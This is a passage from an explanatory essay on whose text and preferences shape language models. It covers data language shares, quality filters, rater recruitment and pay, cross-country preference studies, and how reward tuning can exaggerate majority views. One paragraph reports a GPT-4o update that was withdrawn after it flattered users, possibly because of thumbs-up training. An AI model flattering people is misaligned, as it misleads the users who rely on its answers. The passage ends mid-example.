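| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

German and Japanese have higher ratios than English. The many people who speak English as a second language lower its ratio. If the target population included only native speakers, about 5% of the world's population, the ratio for English would be above 8.

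The effective number of sources measures how concentrated the data are. It equals 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is source i's share of the data. If seven sources contribute equally, the effective number is 7. If one of the seven supplies 50% of the data, another 20%, another 10%, and the other four 5% each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.31, and the effective number is 1/0.31, or about 3.2. The data are then as concentrated as if they came from about 3.2 equal sources.

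For Common Crawl, the eight languages in the table contribute 0.195 to the sum. The remaining quarter of the pages is spread over many smaller languages and adds very little, so the effective number of languages is about 5, although the archive's language detector recognises 160. The effective number is about 1.2 for Llama 2 and below 4 for HPLT 3.0, where English makes up slightly more than half of the corpus and so contributes more than 0.25 to the sum. By this measure HPLT 3.0 is more concentrated than Common Crawl, even though it has an unusual amount of text in languages other than English. The comparison is loose because HPLT 3.0 is counted in tokens and Common Crawl in pages.

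Both measures use language as a proxy for people, which is sometimes a poor one. An essay written in English by a Nigerian novelist, for example, counts as English. The HPLT team also machine-translated good English documents into smaller languages to make extra training text, which raises those languages' ratios without adding anything their speakers wrote.

### What quality filters remove

Developers discard much of the text they crawl, often using a quality filter, a program that scores each page by how closely it resembles text they consider good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that many filters take Wikipedia, books and newswire as the standard. The researchers collected articles from American high school newspapers, matched them to demographic data for each school's area, and scored them with a filter like GPT-3's. According to the summary in *AboutMe* (2024),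 articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality. All the articles were written by students for school newspapers, so the differences do not simply reflect a gap between journalism and forum chat.

*AboutMe* studies websites whose owners describe themselves, and traces part of the effect to subject matter. If a filter's example texts are mostly news, pages about newsworthy subjects score well, and so do pages by people whose work involves those subjects. *QuRating* (2024), which selects text by qualities such as educational value, reports a similar side effect. Selecting for required expertise removed a disproportionate number of pages by beauty therapists and quilters, and selecting for educational value did the same to pages by DJs and drummers. A model can probably teach chemistry without these pages, but they might have helped it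 more with questions about how to spend one's life.

Filtering can also vary by language. The Apertus developers kept only the top-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in twenty large languages, including German, Arabic and Vietnamese. In all other languages, they sampled documents at random, regardless of quality.

Filters against offensive text can also remove text about some groups more than others. Google filtered its C4 corpus with a blocklist of sexual vocabulary, which removes text containing a listed word whatever the context. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran this list and three other filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of the sentences about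 Central Americans.

These rates are less alarming than they look because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. When a sentence about Central Americans is flagged, the blocklist is nearly always involved, but the rates don't show what fraction of all such sentences the filters would remove. The results also vary by filter. A slur list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and a toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans.

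Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The exact percentage means little, since only two students took part and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Word lists still probably remove a good deal of harmless writing about sex and identity.

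### Who rated the answers

Far fewer people produce preference data than produce web text. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. Most relied on fewer than 100 people, and only nine papers documented them well. The table compares three early datasets with Community Alignment.

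| Dataset | Raters | Where they lived | Language | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Mostly the United States and Southeast Asia | At least 96% English | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | 20 people supplied about 80% | United States | English | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later Upwork |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 volunteers, who also wrote the conversations | Anywhere, by self-selection | 35 languages, about 45% English and 27% Spanish | Open call online |
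| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | Data vendor |

OpenAssistant shows that having many raters does not guarantee a representative dataset. Of the volunteers who answered its demographic survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. The dataset covers 35 languages, but its data are so unevenly distributed among them that the effective number of languages is below four.

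Second-hand figures about these pools need checking. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of documents published by five large developers, reports that 53% of InstructGPT's raters were based in Southeast Asia. But in OpenAI's survey, which only 19 raters answered, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Chalkidis also attributes preference data on some 41,000 prompts to OpenAI's customers, but the customers only wrote the prompts, and hired raters ranked the answers. Kirk and colleagues describe the field's raters as overwhelmingly American, which fits Anthropic's early data but not InstructGPT's.

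The respondents to OpenAI's survey named ten nationalities, and the effective number of nationalities is nearly seven. The pool was therefore quite varied by nationality, but it was small, and the respondents were fluent in English and highly educated.

A count of raters also doesn't show how much each one did. The effective number of raters, which accounts for this, is one divided by the sum of all raters' squared shares. If 20 people supply 80% of the comparisons in equal parts, each has a 4% share, and their squared shares sum to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. The effective number then cannot exceed 31, however many others helped, and this limit is lower if the 20 did unequal amounts. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, Kirk and colleagues report that five people gave half the feedback, so the effective number cannot exceed 20. For Community Alignment, where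 the work was spread much more thinly, Zhang and colleagues report a median of 26 conversations per rater and a maximum of 249, so nobody can have supplied much more than half a percent of the total.

Most developers hire raters through intermediaries such as Scale AI and Surge AI, and conditions vary enormously. The vendor for Community Alignment paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone earning $250 a month for 50-hour weeks makes just over a dollar an hour. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. Only 33 checked users' preferences, for example in chatbots, while most labelled data and half moderated content. The researchers reached the workers through a workers'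 collective, so the sample may not be typical of Kenya, let alone the industry. But it shows that Kenyans have worked on data for companies whose recent reports on their models don't mention Kenya.

### Hiring people who agree

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own, using 75% agreement as a flexible cutoff. The researchers also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts and looked for a score of 6 out of 7.

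Such a test can change the pool of raters considerably even when the underlying differences are small. Suppose that half of the applicants would agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons and the other half on 70%, perhaps because they have different ideas about when a joke about religion is offensive. On a test of 40 comparisons with a pass mark of 75%, about 84% of the first group would pass, but only about 31% of the second. Nearly three quarters of the people hired would then come from the first group, even if nobody intended this. The test is useful for removing people who click at random, but it can also reject careful raters with unusual values, because they can get the same scores as careless ones.

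Whether hiring raters for agreement is a fault depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses InstructGPT as an example of what it calls the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Hiring for agreement makes sense for that purpose, but much less so if the company then presents the ratings as evidence of what people in general prefer, because it has rejected some of the people who would have disagreed.

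According to Chalkidis, Anthropic selected the most prolific workers for its early data rather than screening for agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This gave raters more room for personal judgement, but there were very few of them.

### From hired raters to users and written rules

Hired raters are slow and expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes from the start. Anthropic first trained its early reward models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on data from Wikipedia. People who voted on a programming answer were therefore helping to train an assistant without knowing it. Their votes determined which answers were treated as better, but Anthropic chose the forums, and other forums would have had different voters.

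Companies now also collect ratings from the users of their own chatbots. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. It had withdrawn the update within days because the model flattered people, and it thought the clicks might have contributed. Clicks come from many more people and countries than any hired pool of raters. But they leave out people who disliked the product enough to stop using it, and users who click are judging how an answer feels at that moment. The company also decides how much weight clicks get relative to other signals, which matters more than how many people click.

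AI feedback shifts the decision about which answer is better from human raters to whoever writes the judge model's instructions. In Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic argues that this method makes the values explicit, whereas ratings leave them implicit. This is an advantage because anyone can read the list and object to it. According to Chalkidis, the early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and told the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic also added a principle on disability rights, which probably came from a public-input exercise.

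Still, a principle such as "choose the more ethical answer" leaves nearly everything to the judge. As Kirk and colleagues point out, people with different backgrounds understand a word like "ethical" differently, and a judge model's reading of it comes from its earlier training. If one model makes every comparison, the effective number of judges is 1. Even if the written rules come from a document that nearly every country has endorsed, the comparisons don't reflect how different people would have disagreed about applying them.

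### What an audit can't show

A model does not necessarily inherit the skew of its data's source. The Philippines has about 1.4% of the world's people, so among the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey, Filipinos had a representation ratio of about 15, compared with about 4 for Americans. There is still little reason to expect InstructGPT's outlook to be more Filipino than American, because the raters were applying OpenAI's guidelines to answers from a model that had learned mainly from English web text.

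The same caution applies to text, because a developer can show the model its Arabic documents several times, or undo a tendency of the base model with a few thousand example answers. *QuRating* (2024) noted that the effect of filtering on the resulting models was not yet well documented. An audit can point to a possible problem, but finding out whether a source affected a model requires changing the source and retraining.

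Outsiders can't audit the preference data behind the leading commercial models. Chalkidis searched the published documents on OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models for answers to ten questions, such as who the raters were and how many comparisons they made. Nearly all the answers about OpenAI's raters come from the InstructGPT paper, and the company's documents on GPT-4 and later models add nothing about who the raters were. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention "several data work platforms" but don't give the number of workers or their countries. The company reported using some non-English human feedback for Claude 2, but not how much. Google's reports on Gemini don't give the number of comparisons, and they mention diversity of age, gender and ethnicity only for "certain" data projects.

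None of these documents contains the shares needed to calculate a representation ratio or an effective number of raters for a recent frontier model. They also omit the relative weight the developers give to users' clicks, hired raters and AI judges, so even a complete list of raters would not show how much influence the raters had.

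## What people in different countries prefer

An audit of raters can't show whether a different group would have chosen differently, so researchers have to ask other people. Since 2023, several teams have done this on a large scale. They consistently find that people disagree about which answers are better. It is less clear how much of this disagreement reflects differences between countries, or how much would remain if the same people judged the same answers again.

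### How the choice of raters changes the winner

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the best-rated model continued the conversation. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, all from late 2023. Its participants received no guidance on what makes an answer good, whereas InstructGPT's raters had followed OpenAI's guidelines.

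The PRISM team recruited samples in the United States and Britain that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it ran 33 smaller national studies, with quotas so that no world region would dominate. All participants spoke English and came from Prolific, a website where people do paid studies, and the dataset still skews white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), the report on a newer preference dataset, rejects PRISM as a point of comparison partly because it skews Western.

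Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often participants preferred each one to the others, then repeated the ranking for separate groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans were included. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. Rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Claude 2 did well when people could talk about anything and badly on controversial subjects, while a small open model called Zephyr did the opposite.

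Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested 28 newer models on a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. A developer who hires mostly young raters could therefore pick the wrong model for older users in the same country.

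Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a panel of participants at random, took the model that the panel rated highest, and calculated how much the wider population liked it. Larger panels made fewer bad choices. In the American sample, all-male panels chose worse for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels tended to choose slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white, a difference that was not visible in the overall average. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four on the screen, compared with 25% if all four had been equally good.

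People can disagree about which model is better without disagreeing about values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons PRISM's participants gave in written comments on conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The comments may understate the role of values, since someone who wanted a prayer and got a list of coping strategies may simply call the answer unhelpful. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat PRISM's rankings as a measure of cultural values. Participants also had little chance to choose by values, because the answers they compared mostly did not differ in values.

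### Choosing among prepared replies

Zhang and colleagues designed the survey in their Community Alignment study (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) to avoid that problem. Each of the 15,000 adults in the five countries saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", with four short replies to each. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four. One was its default reply, and the other three came from asking it for different perspectives. The researchers picked those three by hand so that two took opposite positions on a value scale and one was balanced. For about 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel scales.

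Americans chose the default reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. This is probably the clearest difference between countries in the study, but it may not reflect a difference in values. For instance, half of the Indian respondents read the replies in Hindi, and a reply that sounds natural in English can be less appealing in translation.

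The study's best-known result leaves these choices out. The default replies usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, so including them would have given people two chances to pick that side. Zhang and colleagues averaged each respondent's remaining choices, and each model's replies, on both scales from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular-rational or self-expression). In all five countries, people's scores centred on the middle, with many people on every side of it. But when the 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their scores were both secular-rational and self-expressive. The researchers concluded that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences.

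The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high on each scale as the lowest-scoring model on that scale. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.6, for example, a person with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would count as matched, while a person with 0.4 and 0.9 would not. The figure does not measure the share of model answers that people liked. It also excludes choices of the default, which made up most of what Americans picked.

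The human scores are also based on very few choices. About 14 of a respondent's 20 prompts used the two scales. An American who picked the default 61% of the time had five or six choices left, or roughly three per scale. Three random picks from a traditional, a balanced and a secular-rational reply average 0.5 or more with probability 17/27, or 63%. Random picks would reach the midpoint on both scales with probability 0.63², or about 40%. If the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, a population with no preference among the prepared replies would therefore produce a figure very close to 41%.

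People clearly weren't choosing entirely at random, or they would not have favoured the default so strongly. But the 41% could come from a country where people had firm and varied preferences, or from one where they hardly cared which of the three replies they got. A better test would be whether people who chose traditional replies to half of the prompts also chose them for the other half. The researchers measured the narrowness of the models' own answers separately, so that finding doesn't depend on how firm people's preferences were.

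The models' tilt was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, their scores were more spread out but stayed mostly in the same corner. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and about free information and saving time in Hindi. Perhaps the model learned different values from Hindi text. But the Hindi answer was also plainer and repetitive, so the model may just have been worse at writing Hindi.

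### When the candidate answers are all alike

Developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a model the same thing several times, which produces answers that differ in wording but often take the same stance. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from GPT-4o to the message about procrastinating, all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Across their models and prompts, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, didn't reliably help because it varies the words rather than the values.

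Raters can't express a preference for a stance they never see. A devout rater in Brazil and a secular one in France may both pick the second "Of course!" response because it is shorter, and their choices will count as agreement in the data.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked a model once for four responses "that represent diverse values", instead of asking it four times. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer in the set makes another answer of that kind less likely. With this prompt, one of GPT-4o's replies suggested spending just five minutes on the postponed task, and another said life isn't all about productivity. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. If every independent draw had the same chance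 of being traditional, the 15% would imply a chance of about 4% per answer, and a rater would have to read about 22 sampled answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

To test whether this matters for training, the team prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's prompts: four samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers with diverse values from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always prefers the more traditional answer, and the researchers used its choices to train Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge rated the adapted model as more traditional than the original, so 50% means no change.

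| Method | Sampled answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt, no training | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The team repeated the test with a smaller Llama model and with judges who favoured secular-rational, survival or self-expression values. Diverse answers worked best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model with survival-oriented examples in its prompt. The gains varied a good deal and were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already leaned towards. But the models learned even those values poorly from sampled answers. When all the candidates are about equally secular, the rater's choice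 of the most secular one gives the model little information about what the rater wants.

Using 21 models to write the answers helped only a little, which matters for developers who hope to get variety by mixing models. The test's rater is artificial, though. It applies a single standard thousands of times, while PRISM's human participants mostly talked about helpfulness. So the experiment shows that training can pick up a strong preference from diverse answers, but not that ordinary raters would express one. The model also determines what counts as diverse, so raters still can't choose an answer that reflects their outlook if Llama doesn't produce one. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure of sampled answers better established than the success of their remedy, which they tested only on the two Inglehart–Welzel scales.

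Researchers dispute how general the monoculture is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often gave remarkably similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study used the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which is bound to be low. They also point out that nobody collected human answers for comparison. They don't settle whether models are unusually alike, but they found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, which fits Zhang and colleagues' result.

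The complaint about unrelated prompts applies less to the Meta study, which compared each model reply with a balanced reply to the same prompt. However, its comparison of people with models is uneven, because people chose from replies that the researchers had selected to be different, whereas the models had to write their own. If 15,000 people had each written a reply to a procrastinating friend, many would probably have written the same thing, such as "Sure, what's up?"

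Zhang and colleagues used their method to build the Community Alignment dataset. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three answers reflecting diverse values and one default answer. In later turns, all four answers reflected diverse values. Two thirds of the dataset's 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with about 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree, which they can't do when each comparison has only one rater.

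### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Many give a different answer when asked again months later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data have the same problem. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant said "Hello" three times, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

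The greeting is weak evidence about values. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of them the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. Fewer cases involved real considerations on both sides, such as a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54. PRISM's participants also saw several answers at once, so a greeting may have scored 10 because the one beside it was better. In 80% of the pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, which is fairly consistent for an unmarked slider.

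They found more troubling results on harm in PluriHarms, another dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because these raters had tended to find them less harmful.

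Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. But nearly a fifth of the verdicts depend on which raters pass a consistency check, so the dataset is a weak basis for fine distinctions between cultures.

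Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so it probably isn't concentrated in particular groups. Random inconsistency makes individuals look more different from one another than they are, but it largely cancels out in a national average. Studies that collect only a few choices per person will therefore exaggerate differences within countries relative to differences between them. Ratings will also differ by country if most raters in one take "helpful" to mean informative and most in another take it to mean comforting, even if they want the same things from an assistant and each rates consistently.

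Forcing people to pick one answer can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians of various ethnic backgrounds to mark each answer as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. The paper uses Malaysia's independence as an illustration. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak on Borneo, was formed in 1963, so either year could be given as the date of independence. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most accepted answer erases legitimate cultural points of view.

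The 79% is less informative than it looks, because generous raters would produce a similar figure with or without any cultural pattern. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have had a 72% chance of getting at least two votes out of three, and about 80% of the prompts would have had more than one such answer. Answers also tied for the most votes on 41% of the prompts, so an arbitrary rule picked the winner. That may be why answers in position A won most often, although those in position B got more votes in total.

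The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. Two raters who would accept either condolence will appear to disagree if the software makes each pick one and they pick differently. A developer may then try to resolve a conflict that hardly exists. Raters can show that they accept both answers with PRISM's sliders or Chua and colleagues' tick boxes, but not with the usual method, which asks them to choose a single best answer.

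### Countries and their neighbours

How large the differences between countries are, relative to those within them, depends heavily on what researchers measure. In the Meta survey, people's positions on the two value scales were much the same in all five countries, yet Americans chose the default reply nearly twice as often as Indians. Yao and colleagues gave standard values questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On one questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. The study had little more than 150 people per country, so some groups must have been small. Small groups have erratic averages, which would inflate the gap within cultures.

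A European study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), points the other way. It compared models' questionnaire answers with those of respondents to the European Social Survey. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and the gap between these two countries was larger than the gap between groups defined by any other single characteristic, such as age. This is partly because the study compared many countries but only a few age groups, and the extremes of a larger set usually lie further apart. The study also measured how closely models' answers match people's, not what people want from models.

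Questionnaires may not be a good guide to what people want in a particular conversation. Yao and colleagues asked the same participants to rank the values that should decide concrete cases, such as a family dispute. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from the language model that translated the rankings into the questionnaire's terms. But people's priorities also changed with the subject, which a single point on a map of national values can't show. Conformity outweighed independence in questions about law and justice, but independence was about three times as important in questions about personal life choices.

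All these studies record what people choose or say in a few minutes, usually for payment and sometimes about prompts that someone else wrote. They don't follow people who took an assistant's advice about a parent or a marriage to see how it turned out. Their coverage is also patchy. The Meta survey used local languages and nationally matched samples but included no African or East Asian country. PRISM reached many more countries, but only through English speakers who do paid studies online. These people may well have more in common with one another than with most people in their own countries, so PRISM probably understates how much countries differ.

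## Whom the ratings should represent and what averaging does

People disagree about which answers are better, so developers have to decide whose ratings to collect and how to combine them. Careful recruitment helps only with the first decision. Even when the raters match the population perfectly, preference tuning can produce a model that almost always gives the answer 70% of them prefer and almost never the one the other 30% prefer.

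### Users, the public or experts

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for raters. They can stand in for a developer's own researchers, as InstructGPT's raters did. They can provide evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or about a community's standards, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Or they can exercise authority, like a small legislature, so that their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if they have no special knowledge.

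Pharmacists are the right people to check a drug dose, while a cross-section of the community should judge a song lyric. Raters who have the authority to decide for everyone else should be a random sample of the public, since nobody elected them and they have no other claim to that authority. The developer also has to agree to accept their verdict.

The case against deciding by majority vote is clearest for factual questions. If each of 101 independent raters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if most people share a misconception, and each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Training a model on the majority view of a large representative panel would therefore be very likely to teach it popular medical myths.

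Political questions are harder to classify. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* would give raters the authority to decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. It accepts that the question has a factual answer, but treats refusal as a matter of democratic legitimacy. This seems a poor example, because a public that mostly believed in a false result could then tell the model not to state the true one. Counting opinions is easier to justify on questions no expert can settle, such as how much space to give each side of the abortion debate.

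González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a varied pool of raters is better even when a question has a right answer. People's social positions affect what they notice, and comparing different viewpoints exposes assumptions that people would miss on their own. For example, primatologists used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

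The primatology example supports diversity more than representativeness. To find out how an answer might harm people, a developer needs some raters from each group it could harm, but not necessarily in proportion to the group's size. The women in primatology could also publish their objections and argue with their colleagues, whereas a rater who notices a mistake that nobody else sees usually clicks on the other answer and is outvoted. González Barman and colleagues recognise this and suggest letting raters discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. Their argument therefore applies better to a panel that writes the raters' guidelines than to thousands of people rating alone.

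They also acknowledge that broad feedback may reduce accuracy in specialised subjects, and suggest giving more weight to raters with relevant expertise. In this context they mention that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, but they cite nothing that connects the fall to the people who gave feedback.

### Which population?

On questions of taste and value, the ratings could most obviously represent an assistant's users, everyone it affects, or the whole world. The answers affect users directly, and a company can reach them easily. But González Barman and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users are probably younger and better educated than most people, and that those who volunteer feedback may differ from other users.

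Many of the people an assistant affects never use it. When a landlord asks it for help with an eviction letter, or a doctor asks for help explaining a diagnosis, the tenant and the patient have an interest in the result. Non-users have a weaker interest in the condolence example, because the choice between a religious and a secular reply hardly affects anyone except the person who reads it. There is little reason to let a majority of other people make that choice, whichever population they come from.

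González Barman and colleagues think a panel that truly represents the world is "hardly possible". A panel of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to national populations would include nearly 180 Indians and about one Swede, so a developer would learn almost nothing about Swedes from it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that global representation would take between 10 and 100 million samples, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 that they say developers collect now. Their figure for current practice is too low for at least one dataset, Community Alignment, which has more than 230,000 comparisons.

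Sahoo and colleagues define representativeness by how closely a model's estimate matches a population's average view. About 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough to measure an average on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, whether they come from one country or from the whole world. But the number grows quickly if a developer wants separate averages for many prompts, languages and groups, and a random sample of the world is very difficult to reach.

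Some values may deserve no representation. González Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist ones, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary because so many countries have accepted it, at least officially. They admit that applying it would not be simple. One difficulty is that the declaration protects both equality and freedom of religion, which can conflict, as with one of their examples of a doubtful rater, a Christian fundamentalist with sexist views. It is probably easier to use the declaration to rule out particular answers than particular raters.

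### From 66% to 99.9%

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. After preference tuning, the language model ideally writes each answer with a probability proportional to

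(starting probability of y) × exp(r(y)/k),

where k is the weight on staying close to the starting model. A small k makes the model follow the scores more aggressively.

Suppose 70% of raters are in group A and 30% are in group B, and each person picks their own group's answer 90% of the time. Group A's answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. The difference between the scores is therefore ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. The table assumes that the starting model writes the two answers equally often.

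| k | Outputs with A's answer | Outputs with B's answer | Average user's chance of getting their own group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70% |

The model reproduces the raters' split at k = 1, but B's answer almost disappears at k = 0.1, although nobody has changed their mind and the ratings represent the population correctly. This is an aggregation failure if the aim is to reflect the range of people's preferences. But users are better served on average at k = 0.1, so somebody who cares only about the average would call it a success. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call this narrowing preference collapse in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training. Training experiments are needed to measure how far it goes in real models.

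The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote A's answer 5% of the time, tuning with the same ratings would raise that to 9% at k = 1, but to 98% at k = 0.1. Tuning with a large k does little to change how often the model expresses a stance that was rare in its earlier training, while a small k can let the ratings almost eliminate a common one.

Suppose instead that the raters are unrepresentative, and 55% of the population belongs to group B. With a representative pool, A's answer would win only 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 46% of comparisons, so the 70% pool has reversed the result. Recruiting the right people would correct this sampling failure, but it wouldn't fix the aggregation. At k = 0.1, the corrected ratings would lead the model to write B's answer 83% of the time, and the 45% of people in group A would get their group's answer only about one time in six.

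Developers can exaggerate a majority even before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many collect several ratings for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. With three random raters per comparison, developers would record A's answer as the winner 73% of the time instead of 66%.

In politics, people accept majority rule partly because the losers of one vote can hope to win the next. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* observes that majority rule is therefore easier to justify when there are votes on many different issues. But a religious minority might lose on questions about condolences, marriage and raising children for the same reason each time, so voting on many separate questions gives it little protection.

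### More than two answers

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose the replies to the message about a loss are a secular condolence, one that gently mentions faith, and a sermon. Suppose 55% of the raters rank the secular reply first, the gentle one second and the sermon third, and the other 45% rank the gentle reply first, the sermon second and the secular one third.

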